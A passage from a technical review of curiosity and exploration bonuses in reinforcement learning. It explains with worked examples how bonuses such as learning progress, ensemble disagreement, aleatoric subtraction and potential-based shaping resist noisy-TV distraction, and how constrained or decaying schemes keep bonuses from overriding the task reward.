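The recorded failures in robots are milder than those in games. Zarifis and colleagues found that raw prediction error favoured large movements of a robot arm, which is the closest case to the attraction that held the wall-tagging agent. *ContactExplorer* (2026), on robot hands, warns that novelty in the measured forces is noisy and unstable because forces jump when a finger makes contact. It adds that rewarding new distances between the hand and an object may not lead the hand to touch the object. These are reasons to expect trouble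 from a badly chosen bonus, but none is a case of a robot giving up its task to pursue one.

### Scores across many games

Individual cases are chosen because they are striking, so they may not show how curious agents do in general. In August 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with no task reward and no signal that a game had ended. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored more points than random play in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent in a larger training run discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to put new things where players make progress, to keep them interested.

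In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play, which is already a low standard. Because these agents were never rewarded for points, the percentages measure only how often novelty and points coincide, not what happens when they conflict.

In the same study's small test with both rewards, the bonus helped in four of five games. The exception appears to be Private Eye, where the average score fell from about 5,020 to 3,037 with the bonus, over three runs whose results varied considerably. In the October 2018 paper, an agent with a forward-model bonus behaved much like the one that oscillated between rooms in Private Eye, among other games. The August paper does not describe its agent's behavior, so the connection is only suggestive.

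Earlier papers had tested each bonus with a different learning algorithm and amount of training, which made it hard to tell what the bonus contributed. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) attached pseudo-counts, ICM and RND to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained every version for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for all the other games.

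The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly and agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. The older pseudo-count method reached about 5,000, as good as any newer method. But success on this game did not predict success on others. On five of the six hard games, the bonuses did about as well as epsilon-greedy, and on Gravitar epsilon-greedy beat the other methods by a significant margin. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent progress on these games may have come from better learning algorithms.

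On easier games, where an agent soon finds points without help, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game but Seaquest, while RND and ICM only matched epsilon-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues say that a bonus can do harm here by "skewing the reward landscape", the distortion described earlier in the corridor example. They contrast this with NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights and leaves the reward unchanged. NoisyNets gave the most consistent results across the games, though it did less well on Montezuma's Revenge.

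These results give designers reason to expect less from a bonus, but they are weaker evidence of capture than the two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The study reports scores and not what the agents did, so a low score could come from capture or from a delay that longer training would have removed. The study also took the weight of each bonus from a game with very rare rewards, and a different weight might have done less harm where rewards are common. RND was at a particular disadvantage, since it ran without the other techniques from its original paper and for about a tenth of the roughly two billion frames used there.

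## Bonuses designed to ignore randomness

Designers have mostly responded to these failures by changing the bonus so that it rewards the agent only for what it can learn from more experience. The oldest method rewards the agent when its predictions improve.

### Learning progress

The system that Schmidhuber built in 1991 used four neural networks. A world model predicted how the environment would react, and a confidence module learned how large the world model's error usually was in each situation. The other two networks chose actions and estimated their long-run value. At every step the system trained the world model and the confidence module on what had just happened, and the agent received the resulting change in the confidence module's estimate:

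bonus = expected error before the update − expected error after it

Once the world model predicts 0.5 for the coin-toss pixel, its squared error averages 0.25 both before and after each update, so the bonus averages zero. A pixel that is always 1 starts with the same error. If an update moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, the error falls to 0.16 and the agent earns 0.09. If the next update moves it to 0.7, the agent earns 0.07. These bonuses telescope, much like the terms in potential-based shaping, so the agent can never earn more than 0.25 in total from learning this pixel.

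Schmidhuber also counted negative changes, so the agent lost reward when the model became less reliable. He also wanted the system to learn the easy parts of an environment before the much harder ones. Rewarding improvement does this because the model improves faster on the easy parts.

He tested the system in a small world where some reactions were random and others deterministic, and measured the model's error on the deterministic ones. That error fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. He compared the system only with random exploration, so the result does not show how much better it was than an agent rewarded for raw error.

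### Measuring progress with neural networks

Progress is harder to measure when the model is a large network trained on images. One update changes the average error only slightly, while the error on a noisy television can vary much more from one image to the next. The difference between two errors therefore mostly reflects this random variation.

Testing the model on the observation it has just trained on is a shortcut that makes the television rewarding again. Suppose each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest toss. After a toss of 1, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. The agent earns a bonus of 0.0475, nearly five times the threshold in the corridor example, although the model is no better at predicting the next toss. A toss of 0 then pushes the prediction back down and earns another bonus.

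To keep randomness from earning a bonus, Schmidhuber suggested slowly training another network to predict how each update would change the world model's output. If the world model is predicting coin tosses, a 1 pushes its output up and a 0 pushes it down, so the expected change is zero.

Forgetting causes a different problem. A network that trains on one room for a long time may get worse at predicting another. The agent can then return to the other room and receive a bonus for relearning what the network forgot. It received no penalty for the forgetting, because that happened while it was elsewhere.

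Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) write in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* that earlier methods for estimating progress directly did not scale, because they relied on quantities that are hard to estimate when actions are continuous and high-dimensional. Their own bonus, γ-Progress, compares the current world model with a copy that lags behind it. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* gives the bonus as the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the current model assigns to what happened divided by the probability the lagging copy assigns.

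Kim and colleagues placed an agent in the middle of a simulated room, where it could only turn and look. Each quarter of the room contained something different, such as a motionless ball, a ball moving back and forth, a ball moving at random, or one ball chasing another. The agent with the γ-Progress bonus learned a better world model than agents with RND or a bonus for disagreement among models. The agent had no task besides learning the model, so the experiment did not test how the bonus competes with a separate task.

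Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced in September 2025, replaces the old copy with a second network that predicts errors:

1. The agent acts, and the current dynamics model predicts the next observation.
2. The agent computes ε, the logarithm of the model's mean squared error on that observation.
3. An error model, trained on the errors of the dynamics model's previous version, predicts the value of ε that the previous version would have had in this situation.
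4. The bonus is the error model's prediction minus ε.
5. At regular intervals, both networks train on recent experience.

The agent avoids the problem with the shortcut by computing ε before the dynamics model trains on the observation. The error model makes the effects of luck average out. Suppose half of a television's images give an ε of 1 and the other half give an ε of 3, and training changes neither. The error model learns to predict 2, so the agent gets a bonus of 1 for an easy image and −1 for a hard one, and the bonuses average zero.

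The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions that include noise that follows a bell curve, that the bonus is at least a fixed fraction of the information the model has gained, and is zero when the model has learned nothing. The first guarantee fails if a single old error replaces the expected old error, because the bonus can then be negative even when the model has learned something.

The simplest test used images of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's bonus declined as the agent finished exploring the area it knew, then jumped after about 20 million steps when the agent entered a new region. The agent had a meaningful score by then, while an RND agent needed about 50 million steps to reach one.

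The researchers also compared scores in three Atari games, each with and without an action that replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases, and the noise never lowered its score by more than 5%. The method that scored highest on unmodified Space Invaders lost its entire score when the photograph action was added.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. It has one bit of uncertainty, and the first toss removes about 0.31 bits of it on average. Further tosses remove the rest, so the total can never exceed one bit. Once the agent is sure the coin is fair, each toss still carries one bit of surprise, but the information gain is zero.

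Viteri and colleagues analysed this reward on their machine with the alarm and the random display. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, the policy that maximises information gain is to find out whether the alarm will ever ring. A reward for surprise favours the random display instead.

The exact formula matters because some rewards for changes in belief favour actions that teach the agent less. Viteri and colleagues give an example with four unknown bits, which make sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals only three, one at a time.

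Suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen worlds. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, which gives a reward of 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning one bit eliminates half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore gives a total reward of 3, so the agent prefers it to learning all four at once. Information gain correctly gives a higher reward for learning all four bits (4) than for learning three (3).

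Computing information gain requires a probability for every possible setting of the model's parameters, which is intractable for a deep network. Researchers therefore approximate information gain, most commonly by training several models and measuring how much they disagree.

### Disagreement among models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models with different initial weights, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

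bonus = average over the models of ‖f_i(s_t, a_t) − f̄(s_t, a_t)‖²

Here f_i is the prediction of one model and f̄ is the average of all five. The models start with different weights, so they make different predictions in unfamiliar places, where they have had no training. In familiar places, they have all learned to make the same prediction.

The models also come to agree about a random outcome, because a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average. If each model predicts the share of 1s among the tosses in its own sample, the variance between models after n tosses is about 0.25/n. It drops below the corridor's threshold of 0.0098 after 26 tosses and reaches 0.0025 after 100. Each model's prediction error is still 0.25, but the agent no longer earns anything for it.

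Pathak and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits, where the bonus for random transitions fell almost to zero while a prediction-error bonus stayed high. They then tested the new bonus in a copy of the television maze, where the agent also received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The new bonus did about as well as prediction error when there was no television, and better when the agent could change channels. This result is more relevant to capture than most tests of these remedies because the agent had a task that the television could distract it from. The new bonus also did better than earlier methods on Atari games with sticky actions, though it started more slowly in Pong.

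The agent performed significantly worse when it measured disagreement by the variance of the models' errors instead of the variance of their predictions. Two models can be wrong by the same amount and still predict quite different things, so equal errors do not mean that the models agree.

The disagreement bonus depends only on predictions, so the agent can calculate how changing an action would change the bonus before it sees the result. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a real robot arm. In a test with new objects, the arm touched an object in about 67% of attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. The two trained arms also used different learning algorithms, so disagreement alone may not explain the gap.

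### When the models fail to agree

An ensemble's members take longer to agree when there is more noise to average. On a screen of 84 by 84 coin-toss pixels, their disagreement after n frames, summed over all 7,056 pixels, is about 1,764/n. Without rescaling, it takes 180,000 frames to fall below the corridor's threshold. With enough data, the ensemble stops rewarding the agent for watching such a screen, but the agent might spend a large part of its training there first.

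The models may also receive random images as inputs. If the current image is a photograph that none of the models has trained on, their predictions can differ as much as they would in a new room.

This may explain why ensembles have passed some noise tests and failed others. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), the published version of their Bank Heist study, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues found that ensembles were robust in small grid worlds where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. But the full-screen photographs that trapped RND in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders also trapped the ensembles. In Mario, the ensembles did considerably worse when random pixels replaced the photographs. The researchers suggest that ensembles stop measuring lack of knowledge properly when the trap contains many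 new states.

Jarrett and colleagues note that large ensembles are difficult to train and often converge to the same outputs before they have learned the environment. The bonus then disappears while there is still something to explore.

Pathak and colleagues describe a case between these extremes, in which a robot plays with a bunch of keys. The movement of the keys is not random, but it is too complicated to predict, so a prediction-error bonus could keep the robot playing indefinitely. With a disagreement bonus, the robot moves on if the models all converge on the same average prediction, but keeps playing if their predictions differ.

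*CIG*, published in May 2026, refines the disagreement bonus for agents that plan by imagining short sequences of steps. An ordinary ensemble rewards each step separately, so the agent can plan to visit the same uncertain junction fifteen times and expect fifteen bonuses. *CIG* subtracts the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps already account for. It also estimates the size of the noise from the models' past errors, so disagreements smaller than the noise make little difference.

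### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach that needs only one network. Their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) predicts both the next observation and how far that prediction is likely to be off. The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

bonus = ‖s_{t+1} − μ‖² − η × (total predicted variance)

Here μ is the predicted observation and η sets how much of the noise to subtract. The 2021 version of the paper explains the idea by splitting the expected error into noise, bias (the model's systematic error) and variance (the error that comes from limited data). Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that a curious agent should look for variance, but it observes only the total error.

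The network learns the variance v by minimising

(squared error)/v + λ log v

The first term penalises a variance that is too small, and the second penalises one that is too large. For the coin toss with λ = 1, the minimum is at v = 0.25, which equals the average squared error. With η = 1, the bonus is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The experiments used settings that subtracted more than this. In the grid worlds, λ was 0.1, and minimising the same expression gives v = 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for the coin toss, ten times the true variance. The researchers set negative bonuses to zero there, which they say compensated for possible overestimates. In the video games, η was 2, so the coin toss would have a bonus of −0.25. A negative bonus penalises the agent for random events, which makes the noise easier to avoid but could also keep the agent from a task that involves some randomness.

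With these settings, AMA explored the grid worlds almost equally well with and without noise, while the noise trapped an agent with a plain prediction-error bonus. RND, which many researchers had assumed to be robust, also performed poorly with noise. In the video games, AMA did better than the other methods when noise was present, but RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than AMA when it was absent. AMA predicted raw pixels in these experiments. The agents in the video games had no task reward, so these tests measured attraction to noise rather than capture.

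The results in the grid worlds depend heavily on λ. In one set of runs with noise, AMA found 92 new states with λ = 0.1 but only 5 with λ = 1. Without noise, it found 100 and 85, respectively. A designer who tuned the agent in an environment without noise would see little reason to prefer 0.1.

AMA can also treat errors caused by incomplete learning as noise. A network that has not yet learned a rule makes large errors, and it may predict a high variance instead of learning the rule, which removes the bonus for learning it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the random part of the error, and that variance predictions become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent needs them most. In Bank Heist, the pixel version of AMA learned that the police do not chase a car that robs no banks, and used this to drive around undisturbed.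 Four of the five runs explored the maze well, and the fifth stopped exploring.

### Curiosity in Hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues explain their method with a bet on a hidden roll of a die. Someone bets on six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die landed on a number from one to five, and the rules then imply a loss. If they didn't know the rules, learning the roll would not help them explain the result. Their understanding of the game can therefore be judged by how well they explain the outcome in hindsight.

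The method trains a generator that takes the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary z of whatever was unpredictable. A reconstructor then predicts the outcome from the state, the action and z, and its error is part of the bonus. If a television switches to a random channel, z can represent the channel and the reconstructor can learn which picture belongs to it, so the error falls to zero even though the channel is unpredictable.

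The generator could copy the whole outcome into z, which would make reconstruction perfect everywhere and leave the agent with no bonus for exploring a new room. To prevent this, a third network, the critic, checks whether z contains information about the preceding state and action. The bonus adds a term for this dependence to the reconstruction error, and training minimises both. If a room always looks the same, its appearance depends on the agent being there, so the generator should leave that appearance out of z. The reconstructor then has to learn it, and the agent earns a bonus until it does.

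Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with suitable weighting, this bonus is at least as large as the gap between the agent's model and the world, and that it disappears when training reaches the optimum. The second result assumes that the networks can represent a perfect solution. A television showing endless detailed images could still produce a bonus if the summary or the reconstructor cannot capture them.

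The researchers added the method to BYOL-Explore and tested the original and modified versions in a small maze without a task reward. When random pixels appeared each time the agent stood still, the original got stuck at once and RND also did badly, but the modified version explored as well as it did without noise. The modified version took slightly longer to adapt when the pixels appeared at random times.

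In Bank Heist, the new version scored far higher than BYOL-Explore, whether or not the agents also received the game score as a reward. The runs with the score are evidence about capture, because BYOL-Explore stopped making progress even though robbing banks earned it points. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, adding the game score helped BYOL-Explore only slightly, while the new version found most of the rooms with or without the score. These results come from three runs per method. The new version also did better in most of the ten hardest Atari games, but that wider test used only one run each.

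### Memories of places and surprises

Two other remedies compare new observations with a memory of earlier ones. The reachability method of Savinov and colleagues (2018) rewards an observation only if it seems to be many steps away from everything the agent has seen in the current episode. The agent stores encodings of earlier observations, and a comparison network, trained on the agent's own experience, judges whether two observations are likely to be within a few steps of each other.

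On a television with a limited number of channels, any channel is one button press from any other. The memory soon contains something close to every picture, so the bonus stops even though the agent still can't predict the next channel. The same applies to the gadget that kept the ICM agent shooting at walls, because a marked wall is only one shot away from an unmarked one.

The method depends on the comparison network recognising that a strange picture is close to the others, which is harder when new images keep arriving. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested a recent related method, EDT, whose bonus is the estimated number of steps to the nearest observation in memory. The paper reports that EDT kept giving larger bonuses for the random digits in the digit experiment. That experiment has no places to travel between, so it is a harsh test for a measure of distance.

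*Beyond Surprise* (2023) compares surprises instead of observations. A predictor such as RND has many outputs, so its errors have a pattern as well as a total size. A memory reconstructs the latest pattern from earlier ones, and the agent gets a bonus only for the part that the memory cannot reconstruct. A television that keeps causing the same kind of surprise therefore becomes less rewarding. Adding this memory to RND improved task performance in the experiment described earlier, where the agent carried a television. A source of endlessly different surprises could still produce bonuses, since the memory would have no similar earlier pattern to use.

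### Comparing the remedies

Most evidence for each remedy comes from its inventors, and the two broadest recent comparisons have the same limitation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested LPM against six other methods, *CIG* tested its own bonus against six, and each found its own method the most robust overall. Neither included Curiosity in Hindsight, and *CIG* also left out LPM and AMA. The results are still useful for comparing the other methods, because a team has little reason to exaggerate the differences among its rivals.

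*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested agents on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. The table gives the average count over five runs for six of the seven methods.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
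|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among models | 91% | 61% |
| EDT | 82% | 54% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| AMA | 33% | 13% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 91% | 13% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but several other methods explored more than LPM without noise. With noise, LPM's result was six percentage points higher than disagreement's, but LPM's results varied by about fifteen points between runs, so the experiment does not establish which of the two is better. AMA did badly even without noise. Its settings may be partly responsible, since its results in the grid worlds depended heavily on λ.

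The results were closer in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Without noise, EDT visited 1,276 places, narrowly beating LPM. LPM came first when one wall showed random pixels and when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood still. On average across the three versions, LPM visited about 8% more places than the next-best method.

In *CIG*'s grid worlds, noise reduced the successes of RND, ICM and three other bonuses to nearly zero. Only *CIG* and Plan2Explore, the two bonuses based purely on disagreement, kept succeeding. Plan2Explore is an earlier method that rewards the disagreement at each imagined step. Multiplying that disagreement by an episodic novelty bonus removed the protection, because the episodic part still rewarded the noise. The exception was a button puzzle, where the same combination did better with noise than without it and outperformed every other method. The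 researchers have no clear explanation for this.

Disagreement has the widest support, because three teams other than its inventors found it fairly robust in at least some environments. The main evidence against relying on it when noise can fill the whole screen comes from Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiments on video games.

### Useless subjects that the agent can learn

All of these bonuses can ignore randomness and still reward learning that is irrelevant to the task. If a television shows a long film with a plot the agent can gradually learn, its predictions improve, its models agree more closely and its uncertainty falls. The agent earns a bonus for all of this, although none of it helps to reach the goal.

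A single film delays an agent rewarded for progress or disagreement but does not capture it, because the reward runs out once the agent has nothing left to learn from the film. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, which models the behaviour of zebrafish, treats this as a drawback because such rewards never reinforce any one behaviour for long. A designer with a task in mind wants the reward to run out, but it won't if the agent always has more to learn.

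Suppose the television shows an endless series of new patterns, each taking 25 steps to learn. If the squared error for each pattern starts at 0.25 and falls steadily to zero, the learning-progress bonus is 0.01 per step. This is just above the corridor's threshold of 0.0098, so the best policy is to keep watching. No part of the series is random, and the agent learns every pattern.

LPM could have the same problem with a single subject, because it measures progress on a logarithmic scale. If each update reduces the error by 1%, the bonus is about 0.01 per step, no matter how small the error already is. The agent would stay with that subject for as long as the model kept improving at that rate.

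Information gain also ignores how useful a fact is. An agent would get a bonus four times as large for learning four bits about the wallpaper in another room as for learning the one bit that tells it which of two corridors leads to the goal.

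## Ways to keep a bonus from deciding the final behaviour

Designers can also let the bonus attract the agent but limit its effect on the agent's final behaviour. The simplest way is to reduce the bonus as training proceeds.

### Shrinking the bonus on a schedule

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the bonus a weight η that can decay over time. In the corridor example, with γ = 0.99 and a television that gives a bonus of 0.02 per step, the best policy is to keep watching while η is above 0.49 and to go to the goal once η falls below that, because the weighted bonus is then less than the threshold of 0.0098. Once η reaches zero, only the task reward counts, although the agent may still show behaviour it learned from the bonus.

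Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, built a method on this idea for advice, meaning any extra reward from a person or another program. They first showed that an earlier method, which learned a potential from the advice, could change the best policy, although its inventors had claimed otherwise. A correction restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps one value estimate Q for the task reward and another, Φ, for the advice. The agent takes the action with the highest

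Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

and ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. In their experiments, PIES sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when it was misleading.

A fixed schedule does not adjust to how well the agent is learning. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the agent may waste experience on bad advice and lose good advice too soon. Something like the second problem appeared in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), where Forbes, Wang and colleagues applied PIES to an RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus's weight fell to zero over the first half of training, leaving the agent the second half to settle on the best policy for the game. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never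 recovered.

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested bonuses on 61 Atari games and found that an RND bonus that shrank steadily did better overall than a constant one. Most of these games are easier to explore than Montezuma's Revenge, so the agent has less need for the bonus late in training. The bonus stopped shrinking at a preset minimum, which need not be zero.

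### Separate value estimates and separate policies

For any policy, the expected return from the composite reward is the expected task return plus the expected bonus return. An agent can therefore learn the two values separately and add them when it chooses an action. Burda and colleagues' RND agent did this, so its estimate of future bonuses could continue past "game over" while its estimate of the score stopped there. PIES also keeps the two values separate, so it can fade the advice without relearning the task values.

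Estimating task and bonus returns separately does not by itself limit the bonus, because the agent still acts on their sum. The bonus can also lower the task estimate, because many algorithms estimate what the agent would earn by following its current policy. If that policy always turns back to the television, the estimated task return of a step towards the goal is zero, even when the goal is only three steps away.

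Training a second policy on the task reward alone keeps the bonus from deciding the final behaviour. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) collect data with an exploration policy trained on both the task reward and the bonus. A separate exploitation policy learns from the same data but ignores the bonus. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) also train two policies in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a policy trained on the sum of the two rewards is a biased estimate of the best task policy until the bonus reaches zero, whereas a separate task policy always reflects the agent's current best estimate. Never Give Up uses a similar separation, and its policy that gives the bonus zero weight played Pong far better than the single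 policy with a permanent bonus.

The bonus still determines what data the task policy gets. If the exploration policy never leaves the television, the task policy has no experience of the goal to learn from. The task policy also has to learn off-policy, from the exploration policy's actions, and this works poorly if the data rarely include the actions the task policy would take.

Chen and colleagues adapted Schäfer and colleagues' method to RND and compared the resulting decoupled agent with others on the games where RND beats an agent without a bonus. They normalised each score by that of the agent without a bonus. The decoupled agent averaged 1.54, while an ordinary RND agent averaged 385. A few games dominate these averages, and the 95% interval for RND runs from 86 to 757, but the decoupled agent clearly lost most of the benefit of the bonus. The result covers one adaptation with one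 learning algorithm, so it does not show that separate policies fail in general.

### Constrained optimisation

Chen and colleagues' method adjusts the bonus's weight according to how much task reward is lost by pursuing the bonus. It searches for the policy with the highest combined return from task reward and bonus, among those that earn as much task reward as the best task policy. The bonus can then affect which of several equally good policies the agent learns, but not at the expense of task reward.

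The best possible task return is unknown, so their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it with a second policy trained on the task reward alone. The exploring policy receives

(1 + α)e_t + i_t

where α is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training. Training alternates between the two policies:

1. The exploring policy collects data, and the algorithm improves the task policy with them.
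2. When that stops helping, the task policy collects data, and the algorithm improves the exploring policy.
3. The algorithm then compares their task returns. It raises α if the exploring policy earns less than the task policy, and lowers α if it earns more.

In the corridor, with a bonus of 0.02 per step, an exploring policy that watches television earns no task reward. If the task policy has found the goal, α rises, and once it exceeds about 1.04 the best exploring policy also goes to the goal. But if neither policy has found the goal, both earn zero task reward and α stays the same, so the constraint doesn't limit the bonus until one of them finds it.

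Chen and colleagues tested this in a small world where the task reward was at the top and a corridor at the bottom contained objects that moved to new random places each episode. The objects distracted an ordinary RND agent, which did worse than an agent without a bonus. EIPO did slightly better than both. Its α fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and then rose.

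Across the 61 Atari games, a run with RND had an estimated 0.49 probability of beating a run without a bonus, so the bonus did not help on average. For EIPO, that probability was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO also beat the fading bonus with probability 0.59. In most games α rose during training, which reduced the bonus's influence, but in Carnival it fell near the end, just as the score jumped. A schedule that only shrinks the bonus could not have made that late change.

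In a smaller set of games, EIPO also beat RND agents whose constant weight the researchers had tuned for each game. The gains were less consistent with inverse-dynamics curiosity in place of RND. EIPO relies on approximations that assume the two policies stay similar, so it does not guarantee that the final policy satisfies the constraint.

### The value of what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues design bonuses by asking what an ideal learner would do. They add the agent's history h_t, which contains every state, action and reward so far, to the state. The full state ⟨s_t, h_t⟩ then describes both where the agent is and what it could know. The resulting decision problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Its best policy is the best way to learn, given the agent's initial beliefs about the world.

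In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating earns a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Each move between them subtracts 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Trying the bush, and returning if it is empty, is worth about 600, so the ideal caterpillar explores.

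The value of a state then splits into two parts:

V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h_0)] + V*(s, h_0)

Here h_0 is the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The last term, the value of opportunity, is what the agent's position is worth under its initial beliefs. The term in brackets, the value of information, is how much the agent's knowledge changes that figure.

On the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. A caterpillar that knew the bush was rich could expect 2,845, so that information would be worth 2,245. If it knew the bush was empty, it could expect only 420, so that information would be worth −180. Weighted by their probabilities, these two values average about +62, so the caterpillar is better off knowing whether the bush is rich or empty.

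Many standard algorithms plan as if they would never learn anything more. A caterpillar that plans this way compares a value of 420 for staying on the weed with 280 for moving to the bush permanently, so it never explores. A bonus for gathering information can correct this mistake, while a bonus for being near the goal corrects an initial estimate of opportunity that is too low.

### Paying for changes in a potential over the history

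Lidayan and colleagues give the agent the change in a potential φ defined on its history:

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

The form is the same as in the original policy-invariance theorem, but φ can now measure knowledge, for instance by counting the different places the agent has visited.

One theorem covers meta-learning, in which a training process searches for a good learning algorithm. Adding a potential-based reward never changes which learning algorithm is best, and no other form of reward guarantees this. In a test, learners had ten pulls to find and use the better of two levers, which paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The potential was the number of times the learner had pulled whichever lever paid out first. The reward based on this potential helped the training process find a good strategy sooner, and the process still converged on the best one. Using that number directly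 as a reward produced learners that stuck too firmly to the first lever that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

The other theorem applies to designers who train a single policy for a single task, as most do. If φ is bounded and never falls during training, then for any positive margin ε there is a training step H after which any policy that maximises the shaped return has a task return within ε of the best possible.

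The proof starts from an episode of N steps that begins at training step t. The shaping rewards telescope, as in the 1999 theorem, and leave

shaped return = task return − φ(h_t) + γ^N φ(h_{t+N})

The term −φ(h_t) is the same for every policy, so only the last term can affect how policies rank. Because φ never falls and is bounded above, it converges. After some step H, φ has less than ε left to rise, so the agent's policy can add less than ε to it during an episode. Any other policy would end the episode with φ at least as high as it was at the start. Shaping can therefore give the agent's policy an advantage of less than ε over any alternative. If the agent's policy still has the highest shaped return, its task return must be within ε of the best.

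This argument requires that φ is bounded and that it never falls. If φ counts different images and a television shows a new one at every step, φ has no bound. Watching for a 100-step episode then always raises φ by 100, which adds about 37 to the episode's shaped return when γ = 0.99. If φ could fall, a policy could let it drop and raise it again in each episode.

### One hundred levers

Lidayan and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 100 levers. One lever gave a reward of 10 at every pull, and the others gave nothing. They trained a DQN agent, which uses Q-learning with a neural network, with γ = 0.9 and no division into episodes. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried.

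An agent that has tried n levers receives 0.9n − n = −0.1n for repeating one of them. Trying a new lever gives 0.9(n + 1) − n, which is 0.9 more, but every later pull then gives 0.1 less than it otherwise would. The discounted sum of those deductions is 0.9, which cancels the initial gain, so the only lasting reason to try a new lever is that it might give a reward of 10.

Over 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers on average than agents that explored at random, and they still settled on the right one. Other agents received an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, equal to ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. They kept switching between the right lever and others.

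The size of the entropy bonus explains the switching. An agent that rotates through ten different levers, including the right one, has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. It receives a bonus of 23 and an average task reward of 1 per step, for a total of 24, while always pulling the right lever gives 10. With a tenth of the weight on the bonus, rotating would give only 3.3, and always pulling the right lever would be better. The experiment therefore shows only that a large entropy bonus can capture an agent. With the history-based potential, by contrast, the designer does not have to get the weight right to keep the best policy unchanged.

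A harder test used a simulated car that starts in a valley and has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom taught the agent to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential left the best policy unchanged but did not help the agent learn, perhaps because the car lost the reward each time it rolled back. Using the greatest distance so far as the potential did help, because rolling back does not reduce it, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

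### Converting prediction-error curiosity

The latest prediction error cannot serve as a potential in the bounded-potential theorem, because this error rises when the agent looks at a noisy television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split curiosity into two parts.

The first part rewards unfamiliar states. Its potential is a fixed model's error on the current state. Because this potential depends only on the state, the 1999 theorem applies.

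The second part rewards learning how the world works. Its potential is the best accuracy the forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, with some smoothing. This potential never falls and has an upper limit, so watching a random television cannot keep raising it, even if the fixed set includes transitions from the television.

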